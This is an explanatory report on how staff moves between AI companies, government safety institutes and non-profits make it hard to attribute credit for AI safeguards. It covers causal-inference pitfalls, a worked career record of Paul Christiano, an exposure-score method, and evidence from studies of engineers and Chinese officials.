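# How staff moves between AI labs and governments affect judgments about who produced AI safeguards

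## Why staff moves make it hard to tell who caused a safeguard

A safeguard is a practice, rule or tool meant to reduce harm from AI, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Adopters of safeguards include the companies that build AI systems, government bodies that test them, and non-profit research groups. People who design safeguards often change jobs among these organisations and bring their methods along. Such a person is a carrier, as is anyone who brings a practice into an organisation by advising it or joining its board. Carriers make it hard to tell which organisation was responsible for a safeguard, because two organisations that seem to have arrived at the same rule separately may have got it from the same person.

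In a hypothetical case, an AI company called Alder publishes a rule in January that gives outside testers two weeks before each model release to try to get instructions for making a pathogen from the model. Alder must wait for their report before it releases the model. In June, a government testing institute publishes a protocol with the same two requirements, written by Joan Pettit, who worked on Alder's safety team until March. In November, a second company, Birch, also publishes a two-week rule. It is hard to tell how much of the credit for the three rules belongs to Alder.

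Counterfactual attribution, the usual way to put that question, credits an actor with a safeguard by asking whether, when and in what form it would have appeared without that actor. If the institute would never have written a protocol without Alder, Alder gets credit for the protocol. If it would have written the same one two years later, Alder gets credit for two years of earlier protection. If it would have published in June anyway, but without making releases wait, Alder gets credit for the wait. But nobody can observe what would have happened without Alder. Statisticians describe each case by its potential outcomes, one with the supposed cause and one without. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review of the field, treats causal inference as a missing-data problem because one of the two outcomes is always missing. Any method of giving credit therefore has to estimate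 or assume the missing outcome.

The comparison test estimates what would have happened without the actor by looking at similar organisations that the actor supposedly did not influence. An evaluator who wants to know what Alder did for the institute might compare it with Birch, which follows the same research, worries about the same risks and has never employed anyone from Alder. Birch adopted the rule too, so the evaluator concludes that the institute would have adopted it without Alder, and that Alder had almost no influence on the institute.

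The timing test uses the order of adoptions and the gaps between them. Alder published first. The institute followed five months later, three months after Pettit left Alder, and Birch came last. An evaluator with only these dates would probably conclude that Alder set the pattern and credit it with all three rules. This verdict is the opposite of the earlier one, though both are based on the same public record, and either could be badly wrong.

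### Three histories behind one job move

Suppose first that the institute had no plans for a protocol until Pettit arrived and argued for one, and that Birch's staff then copied what the institute published. Alder is then behind all three rules. The comparison evaluator missed this because Birch, which was supposed to show what happens without Alder, got its rule from Alder through the institute. This is spillover, which statisticians also call interference, where one organisation influences another that a comparison treats as unaffected. *Peer assessment enhances student learning* (2014), a study of whether students learn more by assessing one another's answers, raises the possibility of spillover between students. A student in the group doing the assessing might come to understand a statistical idea better and explain it to a friend in the other group. The friend's marks would then rise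 too, the gap between the groups would shrink, and the method would look less useful than it is.

Now suppose that the previous autumn a non-profit held a workshop where staff from Alder, Birch and the institute all heard the case for a two-week testing window. All three then started drafting, and Alder finished first because its lawyers happened to be quickest. The workshop is a common source, meaning a person, group or text that several adopters drew on without copying one another. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) gives an example in which two students, Cam and Sam, move to the same neighbourhood, where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam starts eating fast food at once and gains weight. Sam takes the bus to a distant grocery store for some months, but gives up during winter weather and final exams. Someone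 who saw only the two students and the dates could easily think that Cam had influenced Sam. In fact, the restaurants explain both students' habits, and Cam's changed first only because Sam held out longer.

Another possibility is that the institute's director decided in December, before Alder published anything, that the institute would test models ahead of release, then advertised for someone who knew how, and that Pettit got the job because she did. This is selection, in which an organisation hires someone because it has already decided to adopt what that person knows. If a restaurant owner decides to serve sushi and then hires a sushi chef, a regular customer who sees the chef arrive before the sushi may wrongly credit the chef with the idea. Ogburn's nearest equivalent is a pair of injured runners, Pat and Lee, who become friends because of their injuries and then both gain weight, also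 because of their injuries. Their friendship looks like the cause of the weight gain, but the injuries caused both.

Real moves usually mix selection and spillover. The sushi chef did not put sushi on the menu but may well decide which fish the restaurant serves. Similarly, an institute's director can decide on testing before hiring anyone and let the new hire choose the two weeks and the wait. Selection then explains why the protocol exists, and spillover explains its form. This is one reason to separate the "whether", "when" and "in what form" questions of counterfactual attribution, since a single job move can deserve no credit on one and nearly all the credit on another.

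### Confounders, and why spillover is not one

Confounding describes two of these patterns but not spillover, and the difference affects what an evaluator can do about them.

In the usual account, which Ogburn gives, a confounder is something that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and so produces an association that looks causal. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) give a stricter definition in *On the definition of a confounder*. An older definition counted any earlier variable associated with both, but they point out that adjusting for some of these variables creates bias where there was none. They define a confounder as a variable, fixed before the supposed cause, that belongs to a set of variables that is enough to remove the confounding when no smaller part of that set would be enough.

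The workshop is a confounder in this sense because it came before Alder's rule and led both Alder to write that rule and the institute to write its protocol. The director's December decision confounds a different claim, that hiring Pettit caused the protocol, because it led the institute both to hire Pettit and to adopt the protocol. It does not confound the claim that Alder's rule caused the protocol by some other route, because a private decision at the institute did not make Alder publish in January. An evaluator therefore has to specify which causal claim is being tested before asking what confounds it.

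In principle, one can deal with a confounder by holding it fixed. For example, one could look only at organisations that attended the workshop and ask whether those with former Alder staff adopted the rule more often or sooner than those without. In practice, this requires knowing about the workshop. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that influence between linked people is generally hard to distinguish from the similarity that linked them, and that separating the two takes strong assumptions. Ogburn identifies a further problem from their work. A tie between two parties often depends on traits of both, so looking only at tied parties can create an association between their later behaviour even when neither influenced the other. A study that selects pairs of organisations linked by a job move and finds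 that their safeguards are similar is open to this bias.

As VanderWeele and Shpitser note, the ordinary notation for potential outcomes presupposes that what happens to one individual does not depend on what others are exposed to. Spillover violates this no-interference assumption, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Without it, "what the institute would have done without a carrier from Alder" has no single answer. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, calculate that when *N* units may all affect each other, each unit has 2^*N* potential outcomes in each period. Alder, Birch and the institute therefore have eight each per period. What Birch would have done without a carrier, for example, depends on whether the institute had one.

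So there is no third variable to hold fixed, and even assigning Pettit to the institute by lottery would not help. Her move would then have had no link to the workshop or the director's plans, but Birch's staff could still have read her protocol on the institute's website.

*Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports Spiegelman's argument at the American Causal Inference Conference that the assumption of no spillover is mostly unnecessary for valid conclusions, since researchers can now model spillover directly. The post supports her view but describes untangling the spillover as an ill-posed problem (one where many answers fit the data) that needs reasonable prior assumptions to solve. That is fair for an epidemic with thousands of patients. With three organisations and one job move, there is so little data that the prior assumptions would supply most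 of the answer, so the evaluator should state them openly.

### Which way the credit goes wrong

Ignoring spillover from an actor gives that actor too little credit. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, works this out for policies that apply on one side of a boundary and leak across it: whatever reaches the comparison group gets subtracted from the estimated effect, so when the neighbours benefit too, the policy looks weaker than it was. Mealli and Viviens give the general form. They study the difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, on the assumption that the gap between the groups would otherwise have stayed the same. When spillover is possible, the method recovers

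*difference = τ¹ − τ⁰*

where *τ¹* is the total effect on the treated group and *τ⁰* is the effect that reached the untreated one. A result of zero can mean that the treatment did nothing. It can equally mean that it did a great deal, and did as much for both groups. The comparison evaluator who saw the same rule at Birch and at the institute, and scored Alder at nil, had a zero of this kind.

Butts also gives a real example of how hard it can be to choose a comparison. The US government's Empowerment Zones gave businesses incentives to set up in high-poverty neighbourhoods. One group of economists compared the zones with places that had qualified but applied unsuccessfully, which were typically far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Two others compared them with districts within 1,000 feet of the boundary and found no statistically significant effect. Both findings make sense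 if the zones also helped the districts next door. The problem is worse in AI safety because the organisation most like Alder, which is the natural comparison, is also the one most likely to hire from Alder, share advisers with it and read its documents closely.

(The error can flip. If managers at Birch had dropped a planned safeguard because their rival now had one and they saw a chance to release models faster, the comparison would make Alder look better than it was. Butts's rule is that the bias runs opposite to the spillover, whatever its sign.)

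Ignoring a common source gives the first adopter too much credit. The evaluator who went by timing credited Alder with three rules that came from the workshop's organisers, who got no credit. Being first is weak evidence here, since some organisation has to publish first even when all of them draw on the same source, and the quickest may just have the fewest people to sign things off. Similarly, overlooking selection gives too much credit to the carrier, and through the carrier to the former employer, and too little to whoever decided to hire the carrier. The two errors don't reliably cancel. A workshop can prompt all three organisations to test models while Pettit alone persuades the institute to add the wait, and an evaluator who misses both facts will make two errors of unrelated size.

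### The organisations involved

Outside the invented case, the most important companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each has a frontier safety framework, a published policy that calls for stronger protections when the developer finds dangerous abilities in its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, which compares the three policies, says they have similar "bones".

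It is hard to tell who deserves credit for the frameworks in which AI developers scale safeguards to the measured abilities of their systems. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, states that Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company's policy encouraged others, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That evidence is about timing, and the frameworks may also have a common source in METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a computer. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and announced its new name and independence in December 2023. It says that it prototyped the idea of scaling safeguards to measured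 abilities and that many developers have since built policies on it.

Governments test and study advanced AI through public bodies, usually called safety institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 (Kyle, 2025). AISI says its technical staff of more than 100 people includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The American institute has had three names, and a search for its former staff has to cover all of them. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses a third name, in keeping with the executive order that Compton (2026)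 reported in late September 2026 in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Nobody had disclosed their names.

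## Recording who moved, when, and into what role

The three histories of Joan Pettit's move differ mainly in what happened just before and after it. An evaluator needs dates and job duties to choose among them, and usually has to compile this information by hand.

The record has one line for each role a person held. Each line lists the organisation the person left, the one they joined, the leaving date, the starting date, the role, the power it gave them over the practice in question, and any advisory or board seats they held at the same time. Leaving and starting need separate dates because months can pass between them. If the new employer advertised the post, the line also includes the date of the advertisement, which can be the best public evidence of selection.

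The entry in the power column depends on the safeguard. Pettit wrote the institute's testing protocol, so she had as much power as anyone there over pre-release testing, but she may have had none over its rules for storing data. The evaluator should pick the safeguard first and fill in the column for that safeguard alone. If nobody has published a date, the evaluator should leave the date cell blank or enter a range, because a guessed date will look like evidence to later readers.

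### Why seats and advice count as much as jobs

Jobs are the easiest thing to record, but people can shape a lab's safeguards without working there. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they can elect and remove some of its directors, would gain the right to elect a majority within four years, and must receive notice of certain major corporate actions. They could easily see more safety information than a junior engineer at the company, because Anthropic committed to giving the Trust the results of its tests for dangerous abilities and a quarterly report on how well it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy. (Readers quote these commitments in the comments under Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.)

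Stein-Perlman argues that the seats may matter little. Stockholders can apparently overrule or rewrite the Trust, and Anthropic had not published the size of the majority they would need. Anthropic acknowledges that a large enough supermajority can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. So the entry for a seat should give its formal power and, separately, any known use of that power.

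Some people also have influence without holding a formal post. Anthropic thanks John Morley of Yale Law School and several other lawyers for helping to design the Trust and look for weaknesses in it, and none of them would appear in a list of Anthropic's staff or trustees. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British government team that became the AI Safety Institute, reported several similar arrangements. Yarin Gal became its research director while keeping a post at Oxford. Two founders of a non-profit joined on secondment, meaning that their employer lent them. The security firm Trail of Bits agreed to work with the Taskforce under Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, while at OpenAI. A list of jobs would show Khlaaf moving from OpenAI to a consultancy, but not the resulting link between OpenAI's testing and the British government.

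### A full entry: Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He has held posts at two of the three largest AI companies, two governments and a non-profit.

| Organisation | Role | From | To | Power over testing and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researcher, later head of the language model alignment team | 2017 | End of January 2021 | Led alignment research |
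| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Founder and head | By 27 April 2021 | Unclear | Ran the organisation |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Advisory board member | By 7 September 2023 | Unknown | Advice only |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustee | By September 2023 | April 2024 | Shared power to elect directors |
| US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | Head of AI safety, later senior technical advisor | Announced 16 April 2024 | Still listed in September 2026 | Oversaw model evaluations, later recused from them |
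| OpenAI Foundation | Director and member of the Safety and Security Committee | Announced 9 September 2026 | In post on 17 November 2026 | Shared oversight of OpenAI's safety practices |

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, dates the first job to 2017 to 2021. Filan (2021), introducing Christiano in a podcast interview, adds that he finished his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran the language model alignment team. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and spent the next few months planning, doing some research and taking time off. Christiano (2021) wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* on 27 April that he was now working on ARC full-time, so the second line can't be more exact than "by April".

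Christiano left OpenAI the same winter as several colleagues who went on to found Anthropic, and anyone who looked only at departure dates would probably group him with them. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session a few days after the ARC announcement, he said he had left largely to do more theoretical work.

Two more of his roles became public in September 2023. On the 7th the Taskforce named him to its advisory board and, in the same report, announced a partnership with ARC Evals, then part of the organisation he had founded. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Later that month Anthropic listed him among its first five trustees, in an announcement that accompanied its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither body gave the date he started. Anthropic's board had spent a year on the search, so he and the company had probably been talking for some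 time.

Anthropic later stated that he stepped down in April 2024 to join the US institute, and he told a journalist by email that he had resigned before taking the job. Commenters quote both statements under Stein-Perlman's post. The government announced the appointment on 16 April in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, his duties included overseeing national security evaluations of AI models. The end of his British advisory role is harder to date, so the cell for that date stays at "unknown".

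The last line is the most recent and the messiest, because the sources disagree. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. It said he was still a senior advisor at CAISI, the renamed US institute, and would recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) listed him as a member of both boards and described his government work in the past tense. Two months later Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as head of ARC and former head of AI safety at the US institute. Patel and the Foundation could both be right if he has moved from the senior post to an advisory one alongside ARC, but nobody has published the dates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member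 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported on 17 November that he was on the Foundation's board and the committee.

The recusal belongs in the power column, since from then on he had no official say over CAISI's model evaluations. The committee's power also needs a date, because it changed. OpenAI (2024) created the committee to make recommendations to the full board. By September 2026, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), it had final authority over the release of new models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the committee's job as overseeing risk management and wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices.

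Take away the seats and only three lines are left: OpenAI, ARC and the US institute. That shorter record would contain no tie at all to Anthropic or the British government, and none to OpenAI after January 2021. An evaluator who used it to compare ARC, Anthropic and the Taskforce in September 2023 would treat them as strangers to one another, though one man ran or advised all three or helped to oversee them. Even the longer entry is incomplete. The EA Forum also lists Christiano as a board member at Ought, a technical advisor to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, without dates. (Whether he brought a frontier safety framework to any of these places is another matter, and needs other evidence.)

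### What anyone has counted

No research body seems to have published a dataset of staff moves among the AI labs, the non-profit evaluators and the safety institutes. There are only a few partial counts, compiled for different purposes.

The nearest thing to a record of these moves is a network diagram in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026). It links about 60 named leaders to about 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre as the most common origin and destination. The links include investments and research collaborations as well as jobs, so the diagram can't be used to count moves. Fletcher and Khan also conclude that safety-minded staff tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or for new companies. That may be true, but the evidence is a few dozen prominent people, some of whom went back. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left OpenAI for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab,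 and returned together in January 2026. A list of current employers would not show that they had left.

The founding of Anthropic is the largest move of safety staff on public record, but the number of people who moved is uncertain. Fletcher and Khan name eight who left OpenAI between December 2020 and February 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann and Tom Brown. They say all eight left over OpenAI's approach to safety. At the time, OpenAI referred to Dario Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread that tracked the news, adds Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, which would make eleven. It also lists Jacob Jackson, who left to start something else. A later commenter estimated that 90% of the people in the thread had joined Anthropic.

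Whichever figure is right, the group moved together and took charge of the new company, so its members had the knowledge and authority to reproduce what they had done before. Anthropic cannot serve as an independent case for any safeguard that OpenAI already had by early 2021. Frontier safety frameworks came more than two years later, so the founding is much weaker evidence that they had a common source.

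*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) gives the largest count of moves out of government. It lists 98 former senior staff of the Biden administration who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. The Revolving Door Project, an American group that monitors officials' ties to industry, published the list. Its researchers judged seniority by title and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They define an AI company very broadly, including chip makers, lobbying groups, venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups, and consultancies with clients in the industry. The project openly aims to expose companies that hire people likely to hold power under a future Democratic president. Whether such hiring amounts to regulatory capture is a separate dispute. For a record of safeguards, the list is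 a good source of names to check, but it may include many people who never worked on one. It also covers only one administration and only moves out of government, and it gives no total to compare the 98 against.

There is no total for hires from the intelligence services. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. The same article mentions Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025, and an Anthropic advisory council that includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. These people probably bring practices for stopping spies and leaks. Unless other evidence turns up, an evaluator studying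 pre-release testing should record their power over that testing as zero.

The British Taskforce instead counted its researchers' years of experience. It reported growing in 11 weeks from one frontier AI researcher with three years' experience to a team with more than 50 years of combined experience. This figure measures expertise but doesn't show how many people came from where.

Staff moves can in principle be counted automatically. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023, from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, and identifies about 1.2 million AI workers by keywords in their job titles and descriptions. It then links one firm to another if the first hired at least one such worker from the second within the past five years. This method includes junior staff and moves that led to nothing. But keywords for AI skills won't distinguish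 someone who tests models for dangerous abilities from someone who works on ranking advertisements, and a jobs database is a poor source for identifying trustees.

### Which sources to believe

Official notices should take priority as sources for appointments, because the appointing body knows the exact title and powers. The OpenAI Foundation's description of a "non-voting observer" should therefore override Axios's report of a second board seat. Notices are much less useful for departures, which organisations seldom announce. They can also change after publication. OpenAI's page on its safety committee is dated 28 May 2024, but an update of 18 June added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, so using the first date would put him on the committee three weeks early. NIST altered its page on Christiano's 2024 appointment in April 2026. The compiler should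 save a copy of each page and record the date of the visit.

Personal statements come second, and are better than notices for departures and gaps. Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is nearly ideal. In the post, dated Monday 3 November 2025, Carlsmith gives the previous Friday as the last day at Open Philanthropy and mid-November as the start at Anthropic, and specifies the new work as helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets it out. People know when they left, but their stated reasons for leaving deserve more doubt, because departing employees have cause to be polite.

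The third kind of evidence is acknowledgements in papers and policies, which are often the only record of unpaid advice. They show that the adviser and the writers were in contact, but little more. Stein-Perlman, for example, thanks a colleague for suggestions on the post about the Trust but warns that the colleague does not necessarily endorse it.

Press reports rank fourth, but a direct quotation from the person, such as Christiano's email about resigning from the Trust, counts as a personal statement. Career profiles such as LinkedIn pages rank last because their owners write them, seldom give the exact day of a move, and can change them without leaving a record. The forum thread on Anthropic's founders had only profiles as evidence for three departures, so its wording, "apparently left", is suitably cautious. For junior staff, though, a profile may be the only source.

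This ranking applies to dates and titles, but claims about who invented what need more care, whoever makes them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Patel credits Christiano with inventing it, while Fletcher and Khan call John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, its primary architect. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano's contribution as "foundational work". An evaluator who needs to record what Christiano knew when he left OpenAI can use the Foundation's wording, which is compatible with the other two accounts.

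### Who gets left out

Famous people's moves are better documented. Reporters, podcast hosts and two governments have described Christiano's career, while the person who wrote the test code may have one line on a profile page. The Taskforce reported that its team had researchers with experience from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and two other research centres, but gave no names or numbers. Those researchers belong in the record as "at least one, unnamed", since leaving them out would make it look as if the advisory board, whose members are named, had all the influence.

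Working backwards from adopted safeguards causes a worse distortion. Suppose 20 people leave Alder over three years, and five of them join organisations that adopt a testing rule within a year of their arrival. An evaluator who starts from the five rules and looks for former Alder staff will find a move before every adoption. One who starts from the 20 departures will find that adoption followed only a quarter of them, and can check whether organisations that hired nobody from Alder were less likely to adopt one. The first evaluator misses the other 15 moves because nothing prompted a search for them. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting names from old staff pages and the author lists of technical reports, then following everyone for the same length of time, including those whose next jobs seem unimportant.

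### Turning the record into an exposure score

An exposure score sums up how much chance one organisation had to pass a particular safeguard to another through people. For a safeguard that organisation B adopted on a known date, the score from A to B is

*E(A→B) = Σ k × p*

The sum covers every person with ties to both A and B. The value *k* is what the person knew of A's version of the safeguard: 1 if they worked on it, 0.5 if they saw it in use, and 0 if neither. The value *p* is their power over the matter at B: 1 if they wrote or decided the rule, 0.5 if they advised or contributed, and 0 if they had no say. A person counts only if their tie to B began within the five years before B adopted the safeguard, a window taken from *AI Spillover is Different*. The score has a direction, so A to B and B to A need separate sums.

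The table gives these details for the invented case, covering Pettit and three other people. The institute adopted its protocol in June, and Birch adopted its rule in November.

| Direction | Person | *k* | *p* | *k × p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder → institute | Pettit, who wrote the protocol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alder → institute | A recruiter who moved in April | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder → Birch | A consultant on Alder's testing rule, on Birch's advisory panel since February | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
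| Institute → Birch | A tester who joined in September and helped draft Birch's rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only jobs are counted, Alder's score for Birch is zero, which is why Birch looked like a fair comparison. Counting the consultant raises the score to 0.5. There is also an indirect route, because the tester had been running Pettit's protocol. Multiplying along that path adds 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which brings the total to 1 and makes Birch as exposed to Alder as the institute is.

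A high score means only that someone had the opportunity to carry the safeguard. Alder's score for the institute is 1 whether Pettit persuaded a reluctant director to test or the director had already decided to in December and hired her to do it. The *k* column does rule out some explanations. Christiano's years at OpenAI score zero for frontier safety frameworks because OpenAI had no such framework when he left.

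When a date is uncertain, the evaluator can calculate the score for both the earliest and latest possible dates. If Christiano became a trustee before Anthropic settled its first Responsible Scaling Policy, he adds at most 0.5 to ARC's score for Anthropic on that policy; if he joined afterwards, he adds nothing. The weights are arbitrary. Twenty recruits who each saw a rule in use and have a little influence total 5, far above Pettit's 1, although Pettit wrote the protocol. It helps to report the largest single entry next to the sum, and to redo the table with 0.25 and 0.75 in place of 0.5. If the order of the pairs changes, the score is too unstable to use for deciding which organisations make a fair comparison.

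## How often practices travel with people in other fields

An exposure score measures people's opportunity to carry practices between employers, but an evaluator also needs a rough idea of how often they do so. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safeguards, or for AI researchers generally. *AI Spillover is Different* comes closest, but it doesn't track any single practice. Economists and political scientists have made more progress with engineers, biologists and Chinese officials. Most found that people take knowledge and policies with them when they change jobs. However, the average move seems to make only a small difference, and part of the apparent transfer is due to selection.

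### Engineers and scientists

Patents suit this research because their citations to earlier patents can be used to trace ideas from one inventor to the next. Almeida and Kogut (1999) started with highly cited semiconductor patents, used patent records to identify inventors who had changed firms, and looked at where later patents citing the original patents came from. According to *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012), they found that citations were more likely to be local where engineers often moved between local firms, and less likely to be local where engineers often moved between regions. This suggests that knowledge moved with the engineers. But the study compares regions, and places where engineers change jobs often may also have more shared suppliers and informal talk, which would keep ideas local anyway.

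Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-hiring*, used the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones to study when a hire brings knowledge to the new firm. Transfer was more likely when the hiring firm relied less on its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's main line of business. These findings show when transfer is more likely, but not how often it happens. Both studies also use patents to identify who moved, so they miss engineers who never patented again after changing firms, even if they stopped because the new employer ignored everything they knew.

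Azoulay and colleagues avoided that problem by reading CVs. They studied 9,483 elite life scientists in the United States, of whom 2,894 moved between academic institutions at least 50 miles apart from 1975 to 2004. They paired papers that the movers had published before leaving with papers by scientists who stayed put, matching them by journal, year and citation history. Since the movers' papers already existed, better equipment or colleagues at the new institution could not have improved them.

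After the move, citations from near the new workplace rose by 0.069 a year per paper relative to its paired paper, or about one extra citation a year for every 14 or 15 old papers. By the end of the period, the movers' papers had more than twice as many citations from near the new workplace as the stayers' papers had from a randomly chosen distant place. Citations from near the old workplace barely changed.

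The timing complicates this, because scientists at the destination began citing the movers unusually often two years before the move. Azoulay and colleagues take this as strong evidence that universities recruited these people partly for their ideas, as the institute director did in December. Citations then rose more steeply after the movers arrived, so selection and the movers' arrival both seem to have contributed. Citing an idea is also a much weaker step than adopting it. The sample leaves out anyone who went into industry or abroad, although a researcher who leaves a company for a government institute also crosses between sectors.

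Knowledge can also flow back to the places people leave. Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) of American patents that inventors applied for in 1989 and 1990 after moving. These patents received 50% more citations from the inventors' former locations than they would have if the inventors had never lived there. Friendships probably explain much of this. The exposure score misses this kind of flow because Pettit has no formal power at Alder after March, though she may well still socialize with people who do.

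### Officials who carry policies

Government policies resemble safeguards more than patents do, because someone has to decide to adopt them. Yi, Berry and Chen (2018), in *Management Innovation and Policy Diffusion through Leadership Transfer Networks*, tracked government leaders and energy performance across Chinese provinces. They found that improvements spread between provinces where the same managers had served, especially when the institutions were similar. However, performance is an outcome, and a demanding leader can improve it in two provinces without reusing any policies.

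*Portable Innovation, Policy Wormholes, and Innovation Diffusion* (2019) compares climate policies in pairs of cities, drawn from more than 400 in Florida, between 2005 and 2010. The results suggest that city managers took policies to their next city, and that cities also learned from distant places that a manager's career connected them to. In *Policy diffusion through leadership transfer networks*, Liu and Yi (2023) found that Chinese cities' subsidies for electric vehicles spread through indirect career links as well as direct ones from 2009 to 2016. That supports counting the path from Alder to Birch through the institute, though not necessarily at the weight the score gives it.

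The Chinese Communist Party regularly moves leaders between provinces. Lu (2023) studied 47 of these exchanges between 2005 and 2019 in *Leadership Rotations and the Convergence of Subnational Economic Policies in China*. Lu counted how often 9,984 phrases appeared in 465 of the yearly reports that provinces publish on their policy priorities, then measured how far apart each pair of reports was. When two reports came from provinces under the same leader, the difference in phrase frequency shrank by about 22.5% of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values spread. The difference in how the provinces divided their spending also shrank, by 40.6%.

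In one of Lu's examples, Wang Jun was the second-ranking leader of Shanxi from 2009 to 2012 and continued the same coal mine safety policies as the top leader of Inner Mongolia from 2013 to 2016. Both provinces mine a lot of coal, so another leader might have adopted similar policies.

The shared leaders changed which topics the reports covered much more than how they discussed a given topic. That makes sense when a leader sets priorities and a research office drafts the text. Pettit drafted the protocol herself, so she could have influenced its form more than its subject. Lu also found that the resemblance may disappear soon after the leader leaves, and suggests that the central government chooses to move people whose policies it already likes, who then repeat those policies in the hope of another promotion.

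Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn, in Order to Practise*, deal better with selection. They studied city party secretaries, the top local officials, from 1997 to 2013, and argue that when and where a secretary moves depends largely on which posts happen to fall vacant. In June 2014, for example, the party secretary of Suqian wrote online about growing old there, and less than a month later the provincial party committee sent him to Taizhou. Lin and colleagues found no sign that cities were already on different paths before a new secretary arrived. Afterwards, a city was 2.2 percentage points more likely to have policies favouring an industry if the secretary's previous city specialised in it. On average, cities favoured a given industry 37% of the time.

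The largest of these studies, Luo, Wang and Yang's *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2025), identified 115,679 distinct policies in Chinese government documents and scored each prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) on how early it adopted policies that many others later took up. It tracked officials who moved between prefectures to separate the influence of the official from that of the place. Differences among officials explained five times more of the variation in scores than differences among places. This shows that innovative officials stay innovative after moving, but they could be bringing a general taste for new policies rather than specific policies.

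Luo and colleagues also found that when the leader of the place where a policy began left, the policy's spread to other places slowed by 41.6% and did not recover. They explain this by saying that leaders promote their own inventions while they can still claim credit, and that other people promote them less. So a departure can slow a practice's spread as well as help it. If Pettit was the one urging other organisations to copy Alder's rule, fewer of them might have adopted it because she left.

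### A starting estimate

None of this gives the probability that a given job move carried a given practice. The figures from Lin and colleagues can still provide a first guess, because they include both the effect of the move and how common the policy was without it. If *p₀* is the chance of adoption without the carrier and *p₁* the chance with the carrier, then

*share of adoptions due to the move = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁*

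This assumes that a carrier never causes an organisation to reject a practice it would otherwise have adopted. With *p₀* at 37% and *p₁* at 39.2%, the share is 5.6%. So when a new secretary's city favoured an industry from the secretary's old city, it would have done so anyway in about 17 cases out of 18.

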